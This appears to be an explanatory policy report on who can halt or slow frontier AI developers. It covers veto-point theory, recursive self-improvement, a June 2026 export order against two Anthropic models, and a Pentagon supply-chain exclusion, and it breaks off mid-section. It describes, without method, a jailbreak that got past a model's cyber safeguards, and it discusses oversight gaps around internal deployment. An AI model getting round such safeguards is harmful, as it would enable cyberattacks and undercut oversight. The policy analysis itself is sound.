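# Who could slow or halt a leading AI developer during rapid capability gains

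## What a veto point is and which stages of AI development one can reach

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known in late 2026. Their managers choose what to train, what to use internally and what to sell, but they depend on others for money, chips, electricity and legal permission. A veto point is a point in training, using or selling a model where a person or organization outside the company's management can block or delay the next step.

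The term "veto point" comes from the study of why laws fail. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, compared attempts by governments in Switzerland, France and Sweden to introduce national health insurance and curb doctors' fees. Doctors objected in all three countries. By 1970, Switzerland had still not enacted national insurance, France had enacted both insurance and fee controls, and Sweden had gone furthest, putting every hospital doctor on salary. Sweden did this even though its doctors were not weak. They were scarcer than doctors in the other two countries, and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association, while French doctors were split among competing ones.

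The countries differed in the chain of decisions a bill had to pass through. A Swedish government with a secure parliamentary majority could count on its decisions surviving every later stage. French governments of the Fourth Republic had no such majority, so parliament could overturn what ministers had agreed. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed, which gave the doctors a chance to defeat it. Immergut concluded that vetoes belong to points in political institutions rather than to groups in society. For AI, this suggests asking less about who is powerful or alarmed and more about which next step requires someone's consent.

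Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, shifted attention from veto points to the veto players who occupy them. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a decision requires. Tsebelis argued that the status quo is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally.

When a legislative chamber refuses a bill, the old law stays in place, but when nobody acts against an AI company, its training run continues. Outsiders therefore hold a veto by default only where the company needs their consent to proceed. Where an agency must instead order the company to stop, the veto players that matter are inside the government, and each additional court, ministry or chamber that has to agree makes it more likely that the company continues. Tsebelis allowed for such cases when he called "default solution"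 a better term than "status quo" and held that a political system needs to be decisive when the default is harmful.

### Formal and practical vetoes

A formal veto is a legal right to refuse. For AI, the relevant kind is stop power, the legal authority to order a halt to a release, an internal use or a training run. Tsebelis was strict about what counts as formal, and did not treat the upper chambers in Britain and Austria as veto players because they can delay a law but the lower chamber prevails in the end. He did recognise that some people can block decisions through the position they hold, such as the chair of the US Senate armed services committee, who had frustrated nominations and policies of two presidents.

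Someone has a practical veto over an AI developer if they control something the developer cannot replace in time. A company that rents its data centre can probably find another landlord with a year's notice, but if it loses the data centre three weeks into a training run, it may have nowhere to go. The strength of a supplier's veto can therefore change from month to month, depending on notice periods and how much spare capacity exists elsewhere.

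An actor that controls something irreplaceable may not be willing to withhold it. None of the doctors' political victories that Immergut traced had anything to do with a strike, even though doctors had a legal monopoly on medical practice, which looks like an ideal practical veto. A chip maker or landlord that cuts off a leading developer also loses a very large customer.

Vetoes also differ in whether they let an outsider stop a piece of work, only slow it, or redirect it by attaching conditions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists measures for governments to consider that would mostly slow or redirect work: safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues, limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and tax incentives and computing time for safety research. It also suggests preparing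 ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre, which comes closer to a true stop. Slowing one company achieves less if its rivals keep going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes this point about a pause by a single lab, which it says would do little more than change who is in front.

### How a frontier model comes about

AI development starts with money, chips and electricity. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost at hundreds of millions to billions and counted five to ten firms in the United States able to develop such a system. Most of that money buys compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity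 used to train and run AI models.

Training comes next, in two phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds a model huge amounts of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it until its outputs improve. These strengths, called the model weights, are numbers that together with the model's design make up the working model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The developer alternates between refining and testing until the model meets its specification.

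Recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more compute when they answer questions. This makes it hard for an outsider to intervene in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. They add that dangerous properties, if they appear, will probably appear during training, when they are hardest to detect.

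A company usually uses a finished model internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The internal version often differs from the one customers see. Staff may use a "helpful-only" variant that complies with any request, and may let it read the company's code, write experimental code and launch training runs.

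The last stage is release, which makes the model available to customers or the public. A company can sell access to a model that stays on its own servers, and it can end that access within hours. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

| Stage | What the developer needs | Outsiders in contact with it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Investors, lenders, officials who supervise company charters and share sales |
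| Chips and power | Specialised chips, data centres, electricity | Chip makers, data centre owners, electricity suppliers, export authorities |
| Training | Weeks or months of uninterrupted compute | Owners of rented data centres; any government or court with authority over training |
| Internal deployment | Compute to run the model, and staff to direct it | Owners of rented data centres; regulators whose law covers internal use; outside evaluators, if the company admits them |
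| Release | Customers and legal access to markets | Product regulators, export authorities, courts, large customers |

An outsider that can reach a stage of AI development cannot necessarily veto it. Most of the familiar legal tools in the table apply when a product crosses a border or enters a market. One example is the export order that the US Commerce Department issued against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Fewer outsiders can reach internal deployment than any other stage, and for several of them that access depends on a lease, a statute's wording or an invitation.

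A block on a model's release can leave its developer free to use it internally, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make this model, then its most capable, generally available, because of the size of the jump in its capabilities. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's own staff were already using the model "quite broadly", according to the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, and often with more freedom to act and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. In a poll that March, the median respondent among 130 research staff guessed that the model had roughly quadrupled their output (Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower).

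Anthropic itself decided to withhold Mythos Preview. If a government had forbidden only the release, the weights would have stayed on the same servers, and the same researchers would have kept using them and working on the next model. A long ban would affect training runs only slowly and indirectly, by reducing the sales revenue that helps pay for chips.

### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build their successors, so progress speeds up further progress. Some of the public disagreement about whether this has begun comes from people using the phrase in two different ways. In June 2026, Anthropic reserved it for a system able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that nobody had reached that point yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario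 Amodei, as saying later that year that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He meant that AI was playing a growing part in building the next generation, with people still involved.

Better AI systems do more of the AI research, and do it faster. Their research produces better systems, including ones that need less computing power to run, so the same chips support more automated researchers and the loop repeats. Chan and colleagues separate improvements in hardware from improvements in software because new chips and factories take years, while a better model can go back into the research process almost at once. They call the extreme case, in which the loop compresses years of advances into months or less, an "intelligence explosion".

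Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress fades when r is below 1, continues at a steady rate when r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

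The estimates rest on little data, and Chan and colleagues name other frictions that could slow recursive improvement, including a shortage of training data, tasks that resist automation and training runs that can last three months or more. Anthropic already faces one friction because its AI writes code faster than people can review it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether recursive improvement will lead to an intelligence explosion. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, describes a similar split among observers in general. Some see signs that full automation is on the way, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

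Compute is the most important friction to examine when looking for veto points. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If those experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone cannot sustain an explosion, and whoever controls the supply of new chips can influence the pace. If small experiments are informative enough, a developer could make a lot of progress with the chips it already has. Cutting off new deliveries would then do little, and only someone able to intervene in existing data centres could stop the work. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

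Even a moderate version of the loop moves the important decisions inside the company. The pace then depends on whether the company puts a new model to work on research, how many copies it runs and how closely it supervises them, all of which it can decide without selling anything. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage or independent tests that follow a release, although it determines what the company can release later. Staff can also keep adjusting an internal system with no launch date at which a regulator might step in. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to hold back more of their best systems for competitive reasons, some perhaps for as long as the systems are in use.

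The loop also gives outsiders less time to respond. If progress were ten times faster than today, a rule that takes one year to write would arrive after what would be ten years of progress at the current pace. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

### Five questions for every case

The powers that outsiders hold over AI developers come from very different bodies of law and commerce. Five questions make them comparable.

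1. What does the power reach? It may cover release, internal use, training or the growth of compute. A power over release can be absolute and still leave the self-improvement loop running.

2. Who holds it? A single official, a court, a board of investors and a legislature behave differently, and a power that needs several of them to agree is weaker than its wording suggests. The holder's own interests count as well, especially with practical vetoes.

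3. What evidence does the holder need before acting? Kwon and Casper describe a circle here, in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. This is a large part of state capacity, a government's practical ability to learn what is happening, decide, and make its decision hold.

4. How fast does it work? The relevant clock runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment the work actually changes, so it includes gathering evidence, deciding, and any time a court takes. Tsebelis noted that countries with many veto players hand interest rates to a central bank, because the ordinary process is too slow for them. Whether an equivalent body exists for AI is a fair thing to ask of any government.

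5. Who can undo it? A court may suspend an order, a new administration may drop it, a company may settle or switch supplier. Easy reversal weakens a stop, but a stop that nobody can review has dangers of its own: Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

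## The US Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in public use (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*).

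### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

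Some officials already distrusted Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off when the government asked, but the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

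Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rents it computing power, set off the final round. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

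Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At about 1 p.m. they called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Lutnick had barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers by about 10 p.m.

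In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

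In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the 30 June letter for Reuters. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that government testers will get early access to a new model and its safeguards when the model materially advances abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic will also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests. The order covered two models and was in force for 18 days, but it gave the government a continuing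 part in later releases.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in defense of the government that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

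Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the software flaws it uncovered as minor and already known. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times beforehand without hearing an objection, and that the Friday call included no details of the threat. Another source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

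Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

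The public evidence on what this jailbreak could do favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. The government has published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the testing centre, S&P Global (2026) reported.

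Officials may have worried more about future jailbreaks than about this one. Anthropic said the model behind the safeguards was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and a comparison with weaker models does not address that concern. But Bloomberg, which saw a copy of Lutnick's letter, reported that he gave no reasons in it, so outsiders cannot tell what standard he applied. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases across the industry.

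The way the finding reached the government is also relevant to state capacity. Government testers had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and officials knew the release date. They nevertheless acted only after a large investor in the company raised the matter, apparently by chance. (One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, which would make the discovery less accidental.)

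### How the letter worked

Export control law mostly concerns goods that cross a border. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and "technology" need a licence before they leave the country. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

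BIS normally changes those rules in public. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to have a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule.

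Commerce can issue these letters quickly because few people have to agree to them. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not require their formal sign-off, and that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review. In Tsebelis's terms, Commerce faced almost no other veto player inside the government.

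The rule on "deemed exports" extended the order to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled designs to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco counts as an export to France. The rule treats permanent residents as Americans. Lutnick's letter required a licence to send either model abroad or to give it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic employees.

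Lutnick cited two provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains both:

- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

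Neither provision fits the order well. The first concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, while the order covered all foreigners, whatever their country or occupation. Mayer Brown thinks the model's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner.

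The section of the statute that contains the second provision also requires an interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether Lutnick had followed that process. Kessler's later remarks do not settle this, because they concern "is informed" letters and not the statute's rules for emerging technologies.

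### Whether using a model remotely is an export

A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, but the model weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department could require a licence for that exchange only if it counted as an export or as a release of technology to a foreigner.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote three days after the order, before the letter became public, that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. He distinguished three things the government might be controlling: a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, but controlling them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Users plainly do receive the answers, and an answer arguably counts as technology if it contains information necessary to develop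 or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein was least sure about access to the running model, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter became public, is more sceptical. Its argument centres on the meaning of "release". In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because potential access does not reveal the technology itself. BIS has also long classified cloud computing as a service that the regulations do not cover.

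The government could reply that foreigners can extract a model's abilities just by asking it questions. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports covers a program's source code but not the version that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the first from the second. The essay argues that if sharing a running program does not count as a release despite that possibility, giving access to a model should not count as one just because a rival could distill it.

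The argument about the models' answers looks stronger, but Lutnick did not make it. He required a licence for the two models and did not name the controlled items that their answers might help someone build. According to the essay, answers that nobody has requested yet are only potential access, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

BIS's own past positions also count against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. Together, the arguments make the order look weak as applied to customers and much stronger as applied to foreign employees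 who handle the weights.

The main alternative law available to officials was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. It lets the president restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has already used it to stop Americans providing some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, IEEPA would have been an even weaker legal basis than the law officials used. A clause known as the Berman Amendment forbids the use of IEEPA against "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. An existing emergency order on information technology is no better, because it targets imports from foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so officials would have acted much more slowly.

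### The lawsuit

A customer brought the only known court challenge. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5 (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and asked the court to set it aside. It also planned to seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement.

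The court never ruled on these claims. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case days after the government withdrew the order. Anthropic was not a party and did not bring its own challenge. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says that negotiating may get a company faster results than suing. That is probably right for the company, but it means a legally doubtful order can achieve its purpose and be withdrawn before a judge examines it.

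### What stopped and what continued

Because of the order, customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, including people in allied countries and American users whom Lutnick had not mentioned. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

For two weeks, Anthropic employees who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents could not legally use either model. Axios reported that many foreign-born workers needed access for their jobs. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. American staff could still legally use both models, including for AI research, and the letter did not require Anthropic to stop a training run or delay its next model.

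Export law could restrict a company's internal work more than the June order did. A letter covering only the model weights would affect only foreign staff, not customers, and would have a stronger legal basis than the June order. Mayer Brown notes that, on a broad reading, the June letter could already require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems. If BIS applied that reading for months, it could slow a laboratory that depends on foreign researchers. BIS still could not use export law to stop American employees, or AI systems working under them, from training a model on chips in the United States, because that involves no export.

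### Anthropic's rivals

Critics objected that the order held back Anthropic while OpenAI and Google kept selling their models. Anthropic's tests suggested that some of those models could do what Amazon had reported. The four House members asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. Some observers suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from military work earlier in the year. Others worried more about China. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model in mid-June with weights that anyone could download, and a US order cannot withdraw such a model.

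An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government first. This rule would be neutral if officials applied it consistently, and there is some evidence that they meant to. On 26 June, OpenAI said it had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. But OpenAI could plan its launch around the request, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using.

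The damage was also mostly commercial. Anthropic lost sales and some customers' trust shortly after filing to list its shares, but it kept its chips, its model weights and its American researchers. Eighteen days of controls could reduce its market share slightly without greatly changing its place in the race to build better models, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped the order would slow dangerous research.

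### Whether Commerce has used the tool again

Searches of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no second "is informed" letter to an AI developer. This is weak evidence that none was sent, because BIS does not publish the letters, and the June one became known mainly because Anthropic announced it.

BIS did extend its controls to remote access in November 2026, but it did so through a published rule that covers access to chips and is not a general control on the use of AI models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes new licence requirements that apply when foreign data centres provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

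BIS may be able to influence what developers release without sending another letter. In the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory take part in the voluntary pre-release review scheme that President Trump had set up on 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not take part.

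## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the Defense Production Act

Three months before the export order, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military work because the company would not let the armed forces use its models without restriction. Officials relied mainly on the government's power as a customer, but they also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law from the Korean War. Either power might help to slow an AI company, but here officials used them to press Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

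### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

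That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained why. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

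Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, and the government did not dispute it in court.

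Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out, but did not mention the Defense Production Act. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

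Hegseth signed the formal exclusion on 3 March, a week after the meeting. His department's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. The memo was dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Why two courts disagreed

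Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws with similar purposes but different wording. Anthropic had to challenge its exclusion under each law separately because companies contest exclusions under the newer law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
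| Origin | Passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
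| Result in court | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case on the older law, concluded that Congress had aimed that law at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She also found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it. Government lawyers eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model and argued instead that it might "poison" a later version.

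Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the Pentagon's rules required. He never explained why milder measures would not work, and he relied on a risk assessment from Michael, although the rules assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

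The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes the majority in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the judges that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and can supply new versions, even though the government had dropped its claim about installed models.

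Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She interpreted "otherwise manipulate" by the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She wrote that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable immediately becomes a supply chain risk.

The difference in statutory wording explains much of the split. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law. But the courts also disagreed about why officials had acted, which the statutory definitions don't explain. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the majority saw a contract dispute and pointed out that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy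 on AI safety.

The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable argument about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a company can decline military business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Michael argued on CNBC in November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that because the military's suppliers build weapons, a model they may not use for weapons development is a risk to that supply chain. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another model and tell its weapons contractors to do the same, but weaker reasons to use a law against sabotage, because that law would then cover many ordinary suppliers. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can suspend a customer's account for nonpayment.

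The ruling also lets the Pentagon use this power quickly and with little evidence. The majority accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections, and could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each military system that used Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The exclusion under the newer law has applied throughout. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the judges refused to suspend it because they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

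### What the exclusion cost Anthropic

The surviving exclusion bars the Pentagon from using Claude and contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. It does not limit what Anthropic may train, use internally or sell to anyone else. Its scope is unclear. A contractor may not know, for example, whether the ban covers accounting software that runs on Claude, and National Law Review predicts that some contractors will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

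Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have gone much further. Amazon rents data centres to Anthropic and also sells cloud services to the military. Literal enforcement would have forced Amazon to choose between the two customers, and Anthropic could have lost data centres in the middle of a training run. The announcement was the only part of the Pentagon's campaign that could have stopped AI development, and government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the announcement, Trump's order and the exclusion under the older law. She made all three blocks permanent in August.

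Even an unlawful order can do damage before a judge stops it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. By October it said the blacklisting had already cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. These are a litigant's own estimates of lost sales, so they may be high.

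The exclusion does not seem to have discouraged investors. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since then. In November the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is many times the revenue it feared losing in 2026. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than the cost of developing one leading system.

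A high valuation reflects expected growth, not current sales. Lin also thought Anthropic had prospered partly because her 26 March order let most of its government business continue, so its success does not show that the full set of measures would have been harmless. But the narrower exclusion, now nine months old, has probably reduced Anthropic's sales without slowing its research much. The company announced Mythos Preview five weeks after Hegseth signed the exclusion.

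### Whether the Defense Production Act could stop a training run

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lin pointed out that this threat contradicted Hegseth's other one, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the other threat would have treated the company as a danger to it.

Congress has renewed and broadened the Act many times. The 2019 renewal ran until September 2025, so Hegseth's threat depended on a further extension. Before that date, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) examined the Act in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of laws the US government could use to track and license advanced AI.

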